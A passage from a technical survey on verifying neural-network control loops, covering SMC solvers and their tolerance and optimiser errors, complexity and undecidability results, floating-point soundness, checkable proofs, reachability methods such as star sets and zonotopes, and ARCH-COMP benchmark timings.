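A wrong answer is possible only in the middle row, and it is always "satisfiable". In verification, "satisfiable" means that the solver reports a violation, so a tolerance can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a real violation.

If the start region is still [−1, 1] and the target is x' ≤ −1.5001, the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", because the loop cannot go below −1.5. But from x = −1 it misses the target by only 0.0001, and because the network doubles h2, setting h2 to −0.00005 instead of 0 is enough to reach it. That change is well within the tolerance δ = 0.001, so the solver can return "satisfiable" and report x = −1 as the start of a violation. The same can happen with any target threshold between −1.5 and −1.502.

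The tolerance applies to the constraints as the engineer wrote them, so its physical meaning depends on how each constraint is scaled. Multiplying both sides of a constraint by 1,000 makes the tolerance 1,000 times stricter for that constraint. In an unrolled formula, the loop can also amplify slack. While both neurons are inactive, the state grows by half at every step, so a slack of 0.001 in the first state shifts the state nine steps later by about 0.038.

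Shoukry and colleagues consider false alarms of this kind acceptable, because a formula whose answer changes under such a small perturbation usually indicates that the system or model is not robust. This is reasonable when the safety margin is 0.0001, but less convincing over a long horizon, where the same δ can cause a false alarm even when the margin is much larger.

An engineer can test an alarm by running the loop from the reported start. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the same check for networks, noting that evaluating the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it. Here the loop moves from −1 to −1.5, so the alarm is false. This doesn't prove that the query is unsatisfiable, since another start might reach the target. To find out, the solver can run an exact linear program for the same phase assignment. If that program has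 no solution, the solver adds a conflict clause and continues.

### The optimiser's own error

Soundness requires the optimiser to find the minimum total slack to within the solver's tolerance δ. If a real violation exists, the true minimum is zero, so an optimiser that stops within ε of it reports a total slack of at most ε. The solver accepts the violation if ε ≤ δ. If ε is larger, the solver may reject the violation, learn a false conflict clause and finally declare an unsafe loop safe.

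Shoukry and colleagues support this requirement with convergence theorems for standard optimisation methods, but these theorems assume infinitely precise arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, ε has a lower limit that depends on the problem and on the machine precision (about 10^−16 for double precision). Shoukry and colleagues therefore assume that δ stays above a suitable minimum. The assumption is sensible, but the algorithm does not check whether the optimiser achieved the required accuracy on a particular program.

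Conflict clauses make such errors more serious because a false clause also excludes phase assignments that the optimiser never examined. In the robot study, where queries from the same region share clauses, one false clause could delete several real edges from the graph.

### False paths in the graph

The robot study uses the solver to check single steps between regions rather than the safety of a whole trajectory. It then combines the results in a graph, which loses information even if every result is correct.

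In the two-neuron loop, let every state at or below −1.4 be unsafe. Both neurons are inactive in the interiors of the regions [−0.5, 0) and [−1, −0.5), so x' = 1.5x there. The state −0.4 moves to −0.6, which gives an edge from the first region to the second. The state −0.95 moves to −1.425, which gives an edge from the second region to the unsafe set. The graph therefore has a two-step path from [−0.5, 0) to the unsafe set.

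No trajectory follows this path. The lowest start in the first region, −0.5, moves to −0.75 and then to −1.125. Trajectories from the first region enter the middle region at −0.75 or higher, but only states there at or below about −0.933 move on to the unsafe set, so the two edges depend on different states. A single SMC query unrolled over two steps would return the correct answer, because its formula requires the first step to end where the second begins.

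Over unlimited time, the region [−0.5, 0) contains both safe and unsafe starting states. A trajectory from −0.5 goes past −1.4 at the third step, reaching −1.4375. One from −0.4 passes through −0.6, −0.9, −1.35 and −1.325, then converges to −4/3 without reaching −1.4. More than a third of the region is safe, but the graph has to reject all of it.

Smaller regions would help but cannot solve the problem completely. The safe starts below zero form infinitely many separate intervals that get shorter towards zero, such as (−0.415, −0.356) and (−0.277, −0.237). Unsafe starts lie between them, so each safe region of a graph can cover part of only one interval. A graph with finitely many regions will therefore always miss some intervals.

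Sun and colleagues prove a simulation relation in only one direction. It does not guarantee that every state in a region can follow each of the region's edges, so it does not rule out false paths. As they acknowledge, their algorithm is therefore "not guaranteed to search for the maximal" safe set.

A false alarm from the optimiser, like a timeout, leaves in place an edge that should have been removed, which may shrink the safe set. To check whether a path to an obstacle is real, an engineer can unroll the loop along that path and run one more query with each state confined to its corresponding region.

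### Why a fixed horizon is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in one polyhedron from an input in another is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired some problems in the proof, according to Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*.

NP-completeness has two parts. The first is that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. For a ReLU network the proposal is a phase assignment, and one linear program shows whether it works. The second is that the problem is at least as hard as SAT. A small construction shows why. Represent each Boolean variable by a network input v between 0 and 1, and have the network compute

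v − max(0, 2v − 1).

This equals the smaller of v and 1 − v, so requiring it to be 0 forces v to be exactly 0 or 1. A clause such as a ∨ b ∨ ¬c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. One hidden layer can compute all of these expressions. The network can then output 0 for every variable and 1 for every clause exactly when the SAT formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem too.

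Unrolling the loop over T steps produces a formula about T times as long, and a phase assignment for all the steps is still quick to check. The fixed-horizon problem therefore stays in the same complexity class.

### Why unlimited time is impossible in general

No algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every loop. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this in 2024 for a plant that copies the network's output into the next state, x' = u. This plant is linear, with A = 0 and B the identity matrix, so the result applies to the loops that SMC can describe.

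The proof turns a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, into a control loop. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can increase a counter, decrease it (a counter at 0 stays at 0) or jump to another instruction if a counter is 0. The last instruction stops the machine. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

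The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the counters c0 and c1. The network computes the next state. For each line ℓ, a few neurons compute a signal a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise:

a = max(0, max(0, p − ℓ + 1) − 2·max(0, p − ℓ)).

The signal activates only the instruction for the current line. The instructions for counter c0, slightly simplified, work as follows.

| Instruction on line ℓ | New counter | New line |
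|---|---|---|
| increase c0 | c0 + a | p + a |
| decrease c0 | max(0, c0 − a) | p + a |
| jump to line m if c0 = 0 | c0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·max(0, a − c0) |

In the last row, max(0, a − c0) is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is 0. The new line is then ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m. Otherwise, the machine moves to the next line.

A six-line program illustrates the process:

0. increase c0
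1. increase c0
2. decrease c0
3. jump to line 5 if c0 = 0
4. jump to line 2 if c1 = 0
5. stop

The second counter is always 0, so line 4 always jumps. Each triple below gives the line number and then the two counters. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the loop passes through (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0), (3, 1, 0), (4, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0), and reaches line 5 after seven steps. If line 2 increased c0 instead, the loop would never reach line 5.

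If every state with p = 5 counts as unsafe, the loop is unsafe exactly when the machine stops. A verifier that always gave the right answer about safety over unlimited time could therefore decide whether any two-counter machine stops, which is impossible.

Schilling and Zimmermann's proof needs only a single starting state and networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if the state has more variables, because the loop can then compute the original layers one at a time over seven steps.

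The counters can grow without limit, but the difficulty remains even in a bounded state space, such as that of a robot in a room. Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved a similar result for recurrent networks whose neurons clip their values to the range from 0 to 1. Such a network can store unlimited information in the digits of a number in that range if its arithmetic is exact.

A verifier can still detect any unsafe loop by checking horizons of 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with a query that terminates, until it finds a violation. If the loop is safe, the search never ends. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that this kind of search works for a broader class of plants, including ones that switch between several linear equations, as an adaptive cruise control might.

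No verifier for unlimited time can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every loop. The graph method is sound and always finishes, but it is incomplete. Its failure to find the largest safe set is partly unavoidable, because an algorithm that could always determine that set exactly would also solve the halting problem. An inductive invariant can still often prove a particular loop safe.

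### From the model to the deployed program

A deployed controller usually runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic or at lower precision, and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating point, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different control inputs.

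According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce. Standard network file formats also omit implementation details that a proof would need. One response is to verify the controller's C code instead of the mathematical network.

Rounding also affects the verifier. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, see a significant gap between how sound verification methods are in theory and in implementation. SatEX's optimiser error is one example of this gap. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers rounding errors in both the network's execution and the certifier's calculations. A verifier that used exact rational arithmetic would remove only the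 errors in its own calculations.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show how a tiny error can make a control loop fail even when its safety proof is correct. Their robot is at distance p from an obstacle and chooses a forward speed v at least every T seconds. If it can only drive forwards and always keeps p − Tv ≥ 0, it never hits the obstacle. But once p is 0, any positive error in v causes a collision. Braking earlier only delays the collision, since the robot can't reverse and the errors add up.

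The fix is to let the robot reverse and require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is now the largest possible error in the speed. At p = 0 the robot must then back away at a speed of at least δ. Teuber and colleagues verify that a network obeys such a rule for every error within the bound, then use the tool Daisy to generate a fixed-point program whose rounding error stays below that bound. The resulting guarantee holds for unlimited time. They applied the method to adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. They had to change one of the cruise-control rules, which an earlier project had proved safe in exact arithmetic, because it was not robust to errors in the output.

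An SMC formula can include such an error as a bounded disturbance e in each step:

x' = Ax + B(u + e), −η ≤ e ≤ η.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the proof covers every implementation whose output differs from the exact network's by at most η. In the two-neuron loop with η = 0.01, the lowest next state becomes −1.51, so the target x' ≤ −1.5001 is reachable. The alarm that was false for the exact loop would be justified for this implementation.

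A separate analysis has to establish η for the actual program. Verifying the low-precision network directly is also possible, but Teuber and colleagues point out that this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all NP-complete problems.

The plant equation may introduce more error than rounding. Tran and colleagues verified a neural cruise controller over five seconds in which the car ahead brakes. With a linear plant, the controller kept a safe distance if the car ahead started at 27 to 30 metres per second. When they used a continuous-time plant with a small friction term, 0.0001 times the speed squared, the tool found violations in every speed range they tested. A verifier that is sound and complete for the linear plant can still miss these violations.

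### Proofs that others can check

When a solver returns "satisfiable", anyone can check the answer by running the reported trajectory. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to trust because SatEX returns only the verdict. Shoukry and colleagues call their conflict clauses certificates, but each clause only lists the constraints that supposedly conflict, so checking it requires solving the convex program again.

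For linear constraints, the multipliers from Farkas' lemma give a proper proof that no solution exists. For example, when both neurons are inactive in the earlier query with the target x' ≤ −1.6, multiplying x ≥ −1 by 1.5 gives 1.5x ≥ −1.5. Since x' = 1.5x, this means x' ≥ −1.5, which contradicts the target. A checker can verify such a proof using only multiplication, addition and comparison of exact fractions.

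The multipliers may come from a floating-point solver and be slightly wrong. If the solver returns 1.4999999 instead of 1.5, a remainder of 0.0000001x is left. Since x is at least −1, the remainder is at least −0.0000001, and the contradiction still holds. The checker can therefore confirm the result without relying on the solver's accuracy.

The Boolean part needs a proof as well. The solver learned four clauses in this query. The clauses ¬b1 ∨ ¬b2 and ¬b1 ∨ b2 imply ¬b1, while b1 ∨ b2 and b1 ∨ ¬b2 imply b1. This is a contradiction, so no phase assignment is left. This step and the multipliers for each clause complete the proof, so the exact guarantee for "unsatisfiable" no longer depends on the optimiser's accuracy.

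*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that verifiers are large programs tuned for speed and are usually too hard to prove correct, but a proof checker can be small enough to verify. Marabou produces proofs that can be checked this way. Its developers wrote the first checker in C++, which raised doubts about floating-point precision, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Those doubts led to the first formally verified checker for neural network proofs.

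Isac and colleagues report that only a few verifiers produce proofs, and that the one formally verified proof checker they know of lacks support for basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks. Their own verifier writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so existing checkers can read them.

Proof size is another obstacle, since verifiers tend to record many intermediate results that the final argument doesn't use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes the unnecessary ones. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025, work in progress) shortens proofs by splitting them into two parts. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network covers all the behaviour of the original.

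*TorchLean* (2026) brings rounding into the same framework. It uses the proof assistant Lean to check bounds that external optimisers produce, without trusting the optimisers. It also defines the network separately in real arithmetic, in a mathematical model of rounding and in bit-level 32-bit arithmetic, so users can state exactly which version a proof covers.

In the robot study, the safe set is correct if no safe region has an edge to an unsafe one, so a complete proof would have to justify only the deleted edges from safe regions to unsafe ones. In the earlier six-region graph of the two-neuron loop, which has two safe regions and four unsafe ones, eight proofs would be enough. A checker would also have to confirm that the regions cover the state space and that the loop never leaves it.

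The guarantees at each level are as follows.

| Level | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | Always ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query over a fixed horizon, exact arithmetic | correct | correct | yes |
| The same query with tolerance δ | correct if the optimiser's error is at most δ | may be a false alarm | yes |
| Finite abstraction, unlimited time | correct if every deleted edge is impossible | may come from a false path | yes |
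| Longer and longer horizons, exact arithmetic | never returned | correct | only if the loop is unsafe |
| Deployed controller and real plant | correct only if the proof covers rounding and model error | needs a test on the real system | depends on the method |

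## Reachability methods and how they compare

An SMC solver checks whether a violation exists. Most other tools for neural control loops compute the loop's reachable sets and check whether any of them overlaps the unsafe set. The reachable set at time k contains every state the loop can be in k steps after starting in the initial set. To get the next set, a tool computes the control inputs the network can produce from the current set, then applies the plant equation to those states and inputs.

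For a linear plant with a ReLU controller and a polyhedral starting set, each exact reachable set is a finite union of polytopes, but the number of polytopes can grow at every step. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the exact one. These tools are sound because if the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the loop is safe at that time. An overlap doesn't prove that the loop is unsafe, because the loop may never reach the overlapping states.

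### Where the error enters

The simplest tool of this kind would store one interval per state variable. The calculation for the two-neuron loop with starting set [−1, 1] goes as follows.

| Step | Interval for x | Range of u | Interval for x' = 1.5x + u | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 3] | [−5.25, 5.25] | [−1.5, 0.25] |
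| 3 | [−5.25, 5.25] | [−5.25, 8.5] | [−13.125, 16.375] | [−1.5, 0.125] |

The first row is the earlier calculation from the network's output range. The range for u is exact in every row, so all the loss of precision comes from pairing every x with every u, even though x determines u.

The loss compounds with each step. After three steps, the interval is about 18 times as wide as the exact set, which makes the loop look unstable. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) call this the wrapping effect in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* and point out that it can occur even when the separate analyses of network and plant are both tight.

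A tool can reduce the error by cutting the starting set into pieces. If the pieces have width w and one cut is at zero, plain intervals give [−1.5, 0.5 + w] after one step, so twenty pieces of width 0.1 get within 0.1 of the exact set. But with four state variables, twenty pieces per variable make 160,000 boxes. Set representations that keep some of the relation between x and u need fewer pieces.

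### Linear bounds and linear programs

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) keeps this relation by bounding the network's output between two affine functions of its input. The method, often called ReachLP, handles discrete-time linear plants whose matrices may change over time, with bounded noise on the state and the measurements. It works with ReLU and smooth activation functions.

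For each step, the method

1. computes an upper and a lower affine bound on every control input, valid on the current set;
2. chooses, for each face of the next set, whichever of the two bounds pushes that face outwards, which depends on the sign of the plant's response to the input;
3. substitutes the chosen bound into the plant equation and maximises over the current set, which is a linear program.

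On [−1, 1], neuron h2 of the example is inactive, so u = −h1. The line (x + 1)/2 bounds h1 from above, as in the mixed-integer relaxation, and again gives the exact lower end, −1.5.

For the upper end, the method needs a line below h1. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but α determines how tight the bound is. Setting α = 0 gives x' ≤ 1.5x ≤ 1.5, and setting α = 1 gives x' ≤ 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which is the exact value.

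At the second step, even the best lines give a range that is slightly too wide. Starting from [−1.5, 0.5], they give [−1.625, 0.25] instead of [−1.5, 0.25]. The lower end is off by 0.125 because the upper line for h1 allows an output of 0.125 at x = −1, where the true output is 0.

### Semidefinite relaxation

ReachLP builds on Reach-SDP, a slower but tighter method that Hu and colleagues published in 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reach-SDP describes the network's nonlinear parts with quadratic constraints and handles only linear plants. It over-approximates the reachable sets with ellipsoids or polytopes.

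A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, and these three conditions describe it exactly. The third is quadratic. For h1 it gives h1² = h1·x, and therefore

(h1 − x/2)² = h1² − h1·x + x²/4 = x²/4.

On [−1, 1] the right-hand side is at most 1/4, so h1 is at most (x + 1)/2. The quadratic constraints therefore imply the same line that ReachLP uses. A semidefinite program is a convex program whose unknown is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Here it is used to find the combination of all such quadratic constraints that gives the tightest bound. Because the constraints can also involve products of different neurons, the program can find bounds that treating each neuron separately would miss.

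The matrix makes the method computationally demanding. For 100 neurons, a matrix with one row and column per neuron has 5,050 distinct entries, while a linear bound needs only a few numbers per neuron. Everett and colleagues report that their linear programs give looser sets but run much faster, and that dividing the starting set is a good use of some of the saved time. With the starting set divided, their method reduced the excess size of the sets tenfold in half the computing time of Reach-SDP.

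### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In one dimension it is just an interval, but the factors record where each part of the uncertainty comes from. In the example, let x = ξ1 with ξ1 between −1 and 1. On this interval, h1 differs from 0.5x by between 0 and 0.5, so

h1 = 0.5ξ1 + 0.25 + 0.25ξ2,

where the new factor ξ2 covers the error. The plant step then gives

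x' = 1.5ξ1 − h1 = ξ1 − 0.25 − 0.25ξ2,

which ranges over [−1.5, 1]. The network's term −0.5ξ1 partly cancels the plant's 1.5ξ1 because both use the same factor. With plain intervals nothing cancels.

Zonotopes are fast because a linear map only multiplies the generators by a matrix, and each neuron that can change phase adds one factor. Tran and colleagues compared zonotopes with other set representations on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which they analysed without a plant. For one safety property, zonotopes settled 2 of the networks in a total of 3 seconds, NNV's approximate star sets (described below) settled 29 in 52 seconds, and its exact star sets settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds.

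The table compares the results on the two-neuron loop.

| Method | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−5.25, 5.25] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| Zonotopes | [−1.5, 1] | [−2.05, 1.1] |
| Linear bounds, best α | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−1.625, 0.25] |
| Exact | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 0.25] |

### Taylor models for nonlinear plants

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Polynomials can approximate curved relations, so Taylor models suit plants with nonlinear differential equations, for which the SMC encoding has no exact formula.

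They can also help with a ReLU. On [−1, 1], the polynomial 0.5x + 0.5x² + 0.0625 stays within 0.0625 of h1, while the best straight line is off by up to 0.25. Substituting it into the plant equation gives

x' = x − 0.5x² − 0.0625, with an error of at most 0.0625,

and the range is [−1.625, 0.5]. This set is about 6% wider than the exact one, whereas the zonotope is 25% wider.

*Verisig* applies Taylor models to networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons by turning the network itself into a differential equation. For a fixed weighted sum z, the function y(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−zt)) satisfies

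dy/dt = z·y·(1 − y), with y(0) = 1/2,

and at t = 1 it equals the sigmoid of z. A layer therefore becomes a system of differential equations that runs for one unit of artificial time. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system, one that switches between several sets of differential equations, with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. Combined with the plant, it forms one larger hybrid system, which Flow*, an existing reachability tool based on Taylor models, can analyse. The plant may be nonlinear and may itself switch between modes.

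In the *Verisig* experiments, the tool's running time grew linearly with the number of layers. A mixed-integer method that approximated the sigmoid with piecewise-linear functions was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

Later tools approximate the controller directly with a polynomial. Zhang and colleagues list *Verisig 2.0*, which handles sigmoid and tanh, and ReachNN, which uses Bernstein polynomials and also accepts ReLU. Sherlock fits a polynomial to a ReLU network and bounds the error with a mixed-integer program. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) describe the first ARCH-COMP competition for neural control loops in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. In that competition, a degree-2 polynomial approximated a 300-neuron controller to within 0.06, and Sherlock took 19 seconds to verify 20 seconds of motion.

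Zhang and colleagues' own tool, DeepNNC, simulates the whole loop from selected starting states instead of propagating sets, so it doesn't accumulate error. It bounds what happens between those states with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the final state can change with the starting state. It estimates this constant by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far in the simulations by a safety factor, so the bound can be wrong if the loop reacts much more sharply somewhere between the simulated starts. A constant derived from the weights would be safe but often very large. In the two-neuron loop, the slope is at most 1.5 per step, which allows a slope of up to 1.5^10, or about 58, after ten steps.

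### Exact reachable sets

For linear plants with ReLU controllers, reachability analysis can also be exact. NNV, the tool by Tran and colleagues, does this with star sets. A star set has the form

{c + Vα : Pα ≤ q},

where the vector α plays the role of the factors in a zonotope but can satisfy any linear inequalities. An affine map changes only c and V, and cutting the set with a half-space only adds a row to P and q. Both operations are much cheaper than with the polyhedra that NNV's developers used before.

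In the example, the starting set is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Neuron h1 can be in either phase, so the algorithm splits the star at α = 0:

- for 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, u = −α and x' = 0.5α;
- for −1 ≤ α ≤ 0, u = 0 and x' = 1.5α.

Together the two stars cover exactly [−1.5, 0.5]. The state and control input share the same α, so the plant step combines only state-input pairs that occur. Tran and colleagues say this is why stars avoid the large errors that polyhedra caused in closed loops.

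The second step splits one star again, at α = −2/3, where h2 activates. This gives three stars, which grow to four after the third step and 11 after the tenth. Each star corresponds to one phase assignment that trajectories produce, apart from an extra assignment for the single start x = −1. In larger loops the number of stars can grow exponentially, and Tran and colleagues report that it increases quickly over time. NNV's faster mode therefore encloses all the stars in one box after every step, but this discards the relations between state variables.

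Hybrid zonotopes avoid the growing list by storing all the pieces in one object. They extend zonotopes with linear equations between the factors and with binary factors, whose values (−1 or 1) select a piece. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gives the exact next set of a linear plant with a ReLU controller in this form. For each layer, the algorithm applies the weights and then solves mixed-integer programs to find the range of each weighted sum. If a sum is always negative, the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero. If the sum can have either sign, it cuts the set in two, sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part and stores the union as a new hybrid zonotope.

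*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) converts the whole network once into a hybrid zonotope. For a network with n ReLUs, this takes 4n continuous generators, n binary generators and 3n constraints. The analysis attaches a copy at each time step, so the description grows only linearly with the number of steps. For 100 neurons and ten steps, the copies contribute 4,000 continuous generators, 1,000 binary generators and 3,000 constraints.

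The exponential work remains, because checking whether a hybrid zonotope overlaps an unsafe polytope is a mixed-integer problem in which a solver has to search over the binary factors. There is one binary factor per neuron and step, just as an unrolled SMC formula has one Boolean variable per neuron and step. Both describe the same trajectories, but solvers search them differently.

| Representation | Result | Plant | Activation functions |
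|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (ReachLP) | over-approximation | linear, discrete time | ReLU and smooth |
| Quadratic constraints (Reach-SDP) | over-approximation | linear | ReLU and others |
| Star sets (NNV, exact mode) | exact | linear, discrete time | ReLU and saturation |
| Star sets (NNV, approximate mode) | over-approximation | linear or nonlinear | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh |
| Hybrid zonotopes | exact | linear, discrete time | ReLU |
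| Taylor models (*Verisig*) | over-approximation | nonlinear, hybrid | sigmoid, tanh |
| SMC, one query | exact, or δ-complete in floating point | linear, discrete time | ReLU and other piecewise-linear |

### One answer or a whole set

SMC is therefore exact, like some reachability methods, but a reachable set can be used to answer more questions. From the exact set [−1.5, 0.5], an engineer can see that the next state never falls below −1.5 and can check any new obstacle. SMC needs another query for each new target, although conflict clauses that don't involve the target remain valid. To find the lowest reachable state with SMC, the engineer would have to try a series of targets.

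Reachable sets can also prove safety for unlimited time. The exact set after two steps, [−1.5, 0.25], lies inside the set after one step, [−1.5, 0.5], so the state stays within that larger set at every later step.

SMC has the advantage when the loop is unsafe, because a satisfiable query comes with a trajectory. An over-approximation that overlaps the unsafe set doesn't provide one, so the tool has to search for it separately. In approximate mode, NNV simulates the loop from 1,000 random initial states and returns "unknown" if none of the simulations is unsafe.

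Exact star sets give more information than SMC. Suppose states at or below −1.2 are unsafe in the example. Adding 1.5α ≤ −1.2 to the second star leaves −1 ≤ α ≤ −0.8, which contains every starting state that becomes unsafe after one step. A single SMC query would return just one of them.

The exact methods also differ in the unnecessary work they do. The star algorithm never builds a star for an impossible phase assignment, but it has to build one for every possible assignment, even if its states are far from any obstacle. An SMC solver begins with all assignments, including the impossible ones, but can exclude many at once with a short conflict clause. The star algorithm should therefore do well when few assignments are possible, and SMC when many are possible but a few short clauses rule out the violation.

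The robot study combines the two approaches. Its queries are exact, but its graph contains false paths because it loses precision in the same way as enclosing a set in a box does.

### What the competitions measured

The most systematic measurements of closed-loop tools come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that doesn't rank its participants. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents results for five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results on the same benchmarks and the same type of server for the same tools except NNV, which did not take part that year.

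Current tools mix several representations. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because their factors can be multiplied together. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes and assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of once per time step. This assumption changes the problem, and immrax found a violation on a pendulum benchmark that the other tools verified.

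The table shows running times in seconds for seven benchmark instances. All times are from 2026 except those for NNV. A dash means the tool did not prove the property for the full starting set.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | 25 |
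| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 11 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 405 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | – | – | – | – |

The set of solved instances hardly changed between the two years. The main improvement was in speed. After a rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries, JuliaReach took 66 seconds instead of 232 for the cart, and 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum.

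### Horizon, state dimension and network size

A tool that keeps one set of limited size per step does roughly the same work at each step, so its running time grows about linearly with the horizon, but its error can grow much faster. One benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, has a new control input every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA could verify it only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or under 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the sets too loose for most tools.

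The docking benchmark's difficulty is harder to explain. Its plant is linear, and its controller has two layers of tanh neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. But CORA's developers report that their reachable set explodes over time, although simulated trajectories look stable. Sets that grow like this would probably violate a linear condition too. JuliaReach's developers verified the benchmark after halving the range of starting velocities.

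Exact methods, whether they use star sets, hybrid zonotopes or unrolled SMC formulas, keep the sets tight over a long horizon, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

State dimension matters most for tools that split the starting set. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, while CORA took about half a minute. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the original volume. Even a two-dimensional system can require many pieces if the computed reachable sets are loose; NNV, for example, used 1,400 for a single pendulum.

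A single SMC query doesn't partition the state space, and extra state variables only make its convex programs larger. But more dimensions usually allow more phase assignments, and the graph in the robot study grows exponentially with the dimension, as a grid of boxes does.

The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The two navigation controllers are the same size and differ only in training, yet CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the standard controller as the robust one. The robust controller was trained on whole sets of states rather than single points, which makes its response to small input changes easier to bound. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that all the networks in the competition are small by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

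SMC seems more sensitive to depth. In the robot study, finding the feasible phase assignments in a single region took 3.5 hours for a network with 62 neurons in three layers. NNV, in approximate mode, took about 10 seconds per starting set to verify a cruise controller with 100 neurons in five layers over 50 steps, using a discrete-time linear plant. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different computers, plants and starting sets, and NNV's task was easier. NNV did not have to find every phase assignment, and its reachable sets could be loose as long as they did not overlap the unsafe states.

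### No direct comparison with SMC

No published study appears to have tested an SMC solver and a reachability tool on the same neural control loop. No SMC solver took part in ARCH-COMP in 2019, 2025 or 2026. All the tools in the first competition used reachability analysis, although the organisers had not required it. Zhang and colleagues include SMC in a table of methods, but their speed tests cover only DeepNNC, ReachNN*, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0. Tran and colleagues did not test SMC either.

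The closest available comparison is their test on the 45 collision-avoidance networks, which included Reluplex and Marabou, two solvers that also search over ReLU phases. For the safety property mentioned above, exact stars were about 21 times as fast as Reluplex and 14 times as fast as Marabou. But the test had no plant or repeated steps, and neither solver works the same way as SatEX. Solvers have also improved since 2020.

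Most ARCH-COMP benchmarks would be unsuitable for a direct test because their plants are nonlinear or their networks use smooth activation functions. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, fits the SMC grammar. It runs for ten discrete time steps, and its equations for altitude and climb rate are linear. Nine ReLU networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons, determine the advice to the pilot. The pilot then picks one of up to three accelerations, and a few Boolean variables can encode this choice in a formula.

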